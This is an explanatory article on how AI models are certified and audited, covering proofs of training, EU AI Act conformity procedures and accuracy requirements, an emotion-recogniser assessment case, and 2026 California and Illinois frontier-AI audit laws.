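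With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the auditor doesn't have to do that work. This is a short proof that a given program produced the weights from data with a given hash, and it reveals neither the data nor the weights. The proof uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences between processors, but the developer has to train in that arithmetic too. In a 2024 scheme by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, checking a proof took about an eighth of a second. Producing it for a network with ten million weights took about 15 minutes per training step on 16 pictures. One pass through 50,000 pictures has 3,125 such steps, so the proof would take about a month, while a graphics processor does the training in minutes. The method is not currently feasible for large language models.

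| Method | What it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The product contains the file that the certifier examined | A minute or so of computing |
| Signed statement | The developer made this claim about the training | Almost nothing |
| Repeated training | The recorded data and program produce these weights | A second training run on matching hardware |
| Proof-of-learning | The stretches that the auditor repeated are plausible | Storage and part of a training run |
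| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed data and program produce these weights | Far more computing than the training |

Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the model works well, so the acceptance test remains necessary. If the people who labelled the pedestrian pictures left out wheelchair users, the proof would show only that the developer trained on exactly those labels.

A proof also covers only the run that the developer shows. A developer could train twenty models with different seeds, discard nineteen and supply a valid proof for the one that happened to do best on the test. To prevent this, the auditor can require hashes of the data and the program before drawing the seed at random. The developer then has to submit the model that this seed produces.

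## What European and American law requires to be certified

The European Union's AI Act and the state laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026 rely on documents, management systems and audits rather than proofs of training, which still take too much computation for large models. None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for a model.

### How European product law works

For most industrial products, EU law states only the results a product must achieve, called essential requirements, and leaves the technical details to standards. The law on toys, for instance, requires that small parts not choke a young child. A standard gives the size of a cylinder, and any part that fits inside it is too small.

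European standards bodies write such standards at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that this shifts the burden of evidence, because the maker can refer to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line. Makers may use another method if they can justify it, and authorities can still show that a product breaks the law.

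The law also prescribes how somebody must check the product. Decision 768/2008/EC contains a menu of procedures, called modules, from which each product law selects. Many of them involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such work. These are the main ones:

| Module | What somebody examines | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The design documents and the production | The maker |
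| B | A design type, usually with a specimen | A notified body |
| D | The quality system for production | A notified body |
| F | Every finished product, or a random sample from each batch | A notified body |
| G | One individual product | A notified body |
| H | The quality system for design, production and testing | A notified body |
| H1 | The same quality system and the product's design | A notified body |

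Module B covers only the type. The goods on sale differ slightly from the specimen, so makers combine module B with a production module, such as D or F. If a trained model's weights no longer change, every installed copy is identical, and examining one specimen would cover them all. The AI Act's procedures nevertheless resemble modules A and H1 rather than B.

### The AI Act's routes

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop the systems and put them on the market. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is, or protects the safety of, a product that already needs a third-party assessment, such as an MRI scanner. Software that sorts emergency patients by priority is on the list, but software that only types what a doctor dictates probably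 falls into neither group.

Article 43 of the Act, as adopted, assigns the systems to different routes:

| System | Who examines it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as scoring loan applicants | The provider | Its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process (Annex VI) |
| Recognising faces or emotions, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | As in Annex VI or Annex VII |
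| Recognising faces or emotions without such standards | A notified body | The quality management system and the technical documentation (Annex VII) |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Usually a notified body | What the product's own law prescribes, including the AI Act's requirements |

Under Annex VI, nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale, so ISO/IEC's term for the result is "declaration" rather than "certification".

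Under Annex VII, the notified body starts with the documents. It can obtain access to the training and test data and ask for more tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have failed. Nessler and colleagues would make the notified body's own tests the main evidence rather than a fallback.

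Article 17 lists what the quality management system must include, such as procedures for designing and testing the AI system, monitoring it after sale, handling data and managing risks. Like ISO/IEC 42001, Article 17 sets no level of performance. Under Annex VII, the notified body also audits the quality management system periodically.

The high-risk rules apply to systems, and a model is only one part of a system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out a series of actions, such as screening job applications and sending the rejections. If a company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the two have separate duties under different chapters of the Act, so the maker of a recruitment agent can't rely on the model maker's compliance alone.

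A provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The FDA's change plans settle which model an assessment covers in much the same way, but the FDA reviews each plan before authorising it, whereas under Annex VI only the provider reviews the planned changes. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

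The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed providers' duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### What counts as accurate enough

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it gives no figures. The Commission has told the standards bodies that accuracy here means the ability to perform the intended task, not the share of correct answers. The provider must list its measures of accuracy, justify them, and report the expected results overall and for relevant groups of people.

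*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that measurement alone cannot determine what level of accuracy is appropriate. A provider has to choose the measures, decide how to balance them, select the data and set the pass mark, and each choice affects which errors people will suffer.

Their example is an app for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which never reports it could score about the same. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 users have melanoma and a provider compares three programs:

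| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 | 998 | 90.0% |
| B | 10 of 20 | 100 | 98.9% |
| C, which never reports melanoma | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% |

Program C has the highest accuracy and is useless. To choose between A and B, the provider has to decide how bad a missed melanoma is. If it is as bad as *w* false alarms, A's errors have a total cost of *w* + 998 and B's of 10*w* + 100, so A is better when

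*w* > 898/9 ≈ 100.

Doctors can describe what happens to patients in each case, but no test of the programs can determine *w*.

The choice of data can also reverse the ranking. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients in a skin clinic have melanoma, and each program detects the same share of melanomas and clears the same share of healthy people as before. Then A is right in 91.0% of cases and B in 89.2%. The intended use limits this choice, since a provider who sells an app to the public shouldn't test it only on clinic patients. But people worried about a mole would be a third population, and the provider would have to estimate how common melanoma is among them.

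Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, official guideline or court ruling that clarifies what level is appropriate. They are also unsure whether anyone is developing the benchmarks that Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage.

### Whether the standards will set thresholds

CEN-CENELEC are writing separate standards for different parts of the Act. The draft prEN 18286 covers quality management, prEN 18228 covers risk management, and prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18286 completed its public enquiry, which is open to outside comment, in January 2026. In April the other two were still confidential working drafts and had not reached public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. A finished standard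 gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

The quality management standard is procedural by nature, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to be procedural too. They think it will cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document, but will let providers decide how accurate a system must be. They expect this because European standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The draft is confidential, so outsiders can't check this prediction against it.

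Bisconti and Galisai defend procedural standards. A miss rate acceptable for moderating online comments would be unacceptable for diagnosing patients, so no general standard can set a meaningful limit for both. They propose that general standards define the tests and documents, and that separate standards for each sector set the limits. A medical standard could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity, and a railway standard could set different limits, but laboratories could use the same test methods for both.

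The proposal also covers systems that respond differently each time. Laboratories would have to find that measured properties, such as the error rate, remain stable when they change the random seed or the hardware within stated limits, but they wouldn't have to obtain identical outputs. A provider would report confidence intervals and the variation between runs.

This is a good argument against one limit for all AI systems, but it depends on sector standards being written. If a general procedural standard comes first, a provider's system could be presumed accurate enough because the provider followed that standard, even though the provider chose the pass mark. This would mean judging the model by the provider's process, which is unreliable for any property that varies between training runs. Authorities could still challenge the system, but they would have to argue about the word "appropriate"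 without a number.

Makers of medical devices already use numerical targets in one narrow field, the inspection of products for defects. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) discusses neural networks that inspect products such as pacemakers and heart valves. For high-risk inspections, makers typically want 95% confidence that the inspection detects at least 99% of defects. If the test allows no missed defects, it requires 299 defective parts, by the same calculation as for error-free dictation recordings. The two percentages are industry practice, not law, but they show that a sector can agree on a strict test.

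Even this test is hard to carry out, because if one part in 1,000 is defective, a factory has to make about 299,000 parts to obtain 299 defective ones. Good practice therefore allows artificial defects when real ones are unavailable, but a network that finds every scratch an engineer made on purpose may miss those a worn machine makes.

### An emotion recogniser that passed

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried out an assessment on a small system, software for an art installation in which a film changes according to the emotions on a viewer's face. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, but they had time to assess only two, reliability and fairness.

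The original model was no longer in development, so the team first rebuilt it. The rebuilt model distinguished four emotions with an accuracy of 53.88%. Its average confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it assigned all four emotions equal probability. The pictures had no labels for age, race or gender, so nobody could check whether the model treated groups differently.

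The team added pictures and demographic labels and trained a larger model, which scored 68.19%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%. This shows that an assessment can lead developers to find and fix faults. But the two scores come from different sets of pictures, which may explain part of the improvement.

Autischer and colleagues also count the rise in the model's confidence to 78.7% as an improvement. The old model's accuracy was twice its stated confidence, so a user who relied on that confidence would have been too cautious. If the new figures are averages over the same pictures, the new model's accuracy is about ten percentage points below its stated confidence, and the same user would now trust it too much.

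The new model passed even though it got only 45.61% right for people aged 70 and over. It would have failed if the 60% minimum had applied to each age group. The team couldn't find more pictures of older people and noted that they were not the installation's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but the team acknowledged that other uses would require a remedy before certification.

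Passing did not establish conformity with the AI Act, as Autischer and colleagues explain. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the Act requires its own procedure, a quality management system and monitoring after sale. The Act also prohibits emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Even for permitted uses, the developers could not at present assess the system themselves, because Article 43 requires a notified body for emotion recognition, among other biometric uses, as long as there are no harmonised standards to apply.

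### Audits in California and Illinois

The American state laws of 2026 are mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. An earlier California law required the large ones to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", in effect a safety plan. On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws about the people who might audit these companies.

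SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for them, including expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and independence from the companies they assess. The companies may pay them at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines the audit as one of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor.

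A March 2025 version of the bill, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have protected developers from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model. In another version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, auditors would have checked whether the AI system or model itself complied with state law. The enacted law has neither provision. The Office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, still describes its purpose as independent assessments of AI systems and models, but the audit the law defines covers a company's controls.

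AB 1405 regulates auditors more widely. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may conduct such audits in California. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. To register, an auditor supplies information such as its procedures and any accreditation it holds. The law doesn't require the state to test an auditor's competence before registering it, so registration is weaker evidence of competence than accreditation in ISO/IEC's sense.

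The auditor's report must state, among other things, whether the company has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It must also list the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety plan and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

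The Illinois plan must address catastrophic risk. The General Assembly's text defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the required checks "safety audits of frontier AI models". That description could mislead, because an auditor can confirm that a company complies with the law without establishing that its model is safe.

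### When a company follows a weak plan

Suppose one developer's plan promises 500 hours of outside testing before each release, but the developer does only 450. A competitor promises 20 hours and does 20. An auditor who compares each company with its own plan would report a failure only at the first, although it did more than twenty times as much testing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

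In California, the competitor's audit report would state that the company had adhered to its protocols. The auditor must follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, so they might still criticise the plan if a standard required more testing. If somebody sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the action, so a victim could argue that the plan was too weak even if the audit was clean.

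The Illinois law requires a developer's plan to address risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from the company's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). LegiScan's summary doesn't specify a level of safety, so a plan that covers every subject with modest promises would probably pass. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

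Checking companies against their own plans has some advantages. An auditor can do it now, before scientists agree on how to measure catastrophic risk. Because the plans are public, journalists and competitors can see who promised 500 hours and who promised 20. A company that quietly abandons a promise risks a penalty. If legislators had set the number of hours, they might have chosen badly and found the mistake hard to correct.

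The AI Act gives a provider less protection if its plan is weak. Article 15 applies whatever the provider's quality management system contains, so a provider that follows its own procedures can still breach the article by selling a system that is not accurate enough. To act, an authority has to show that the system's accuracy was inappropriate for its intended use, which is harder than showing that a company broke a written promise.

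A bill in the US Congress would make auditors judge the plans themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether their plans, governance and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The developer that promised 20 hours of testing could then fail despite keeping its promise. But two competent verifiers would reach the same verdict only if someone first defined what level of risk is acceptable.
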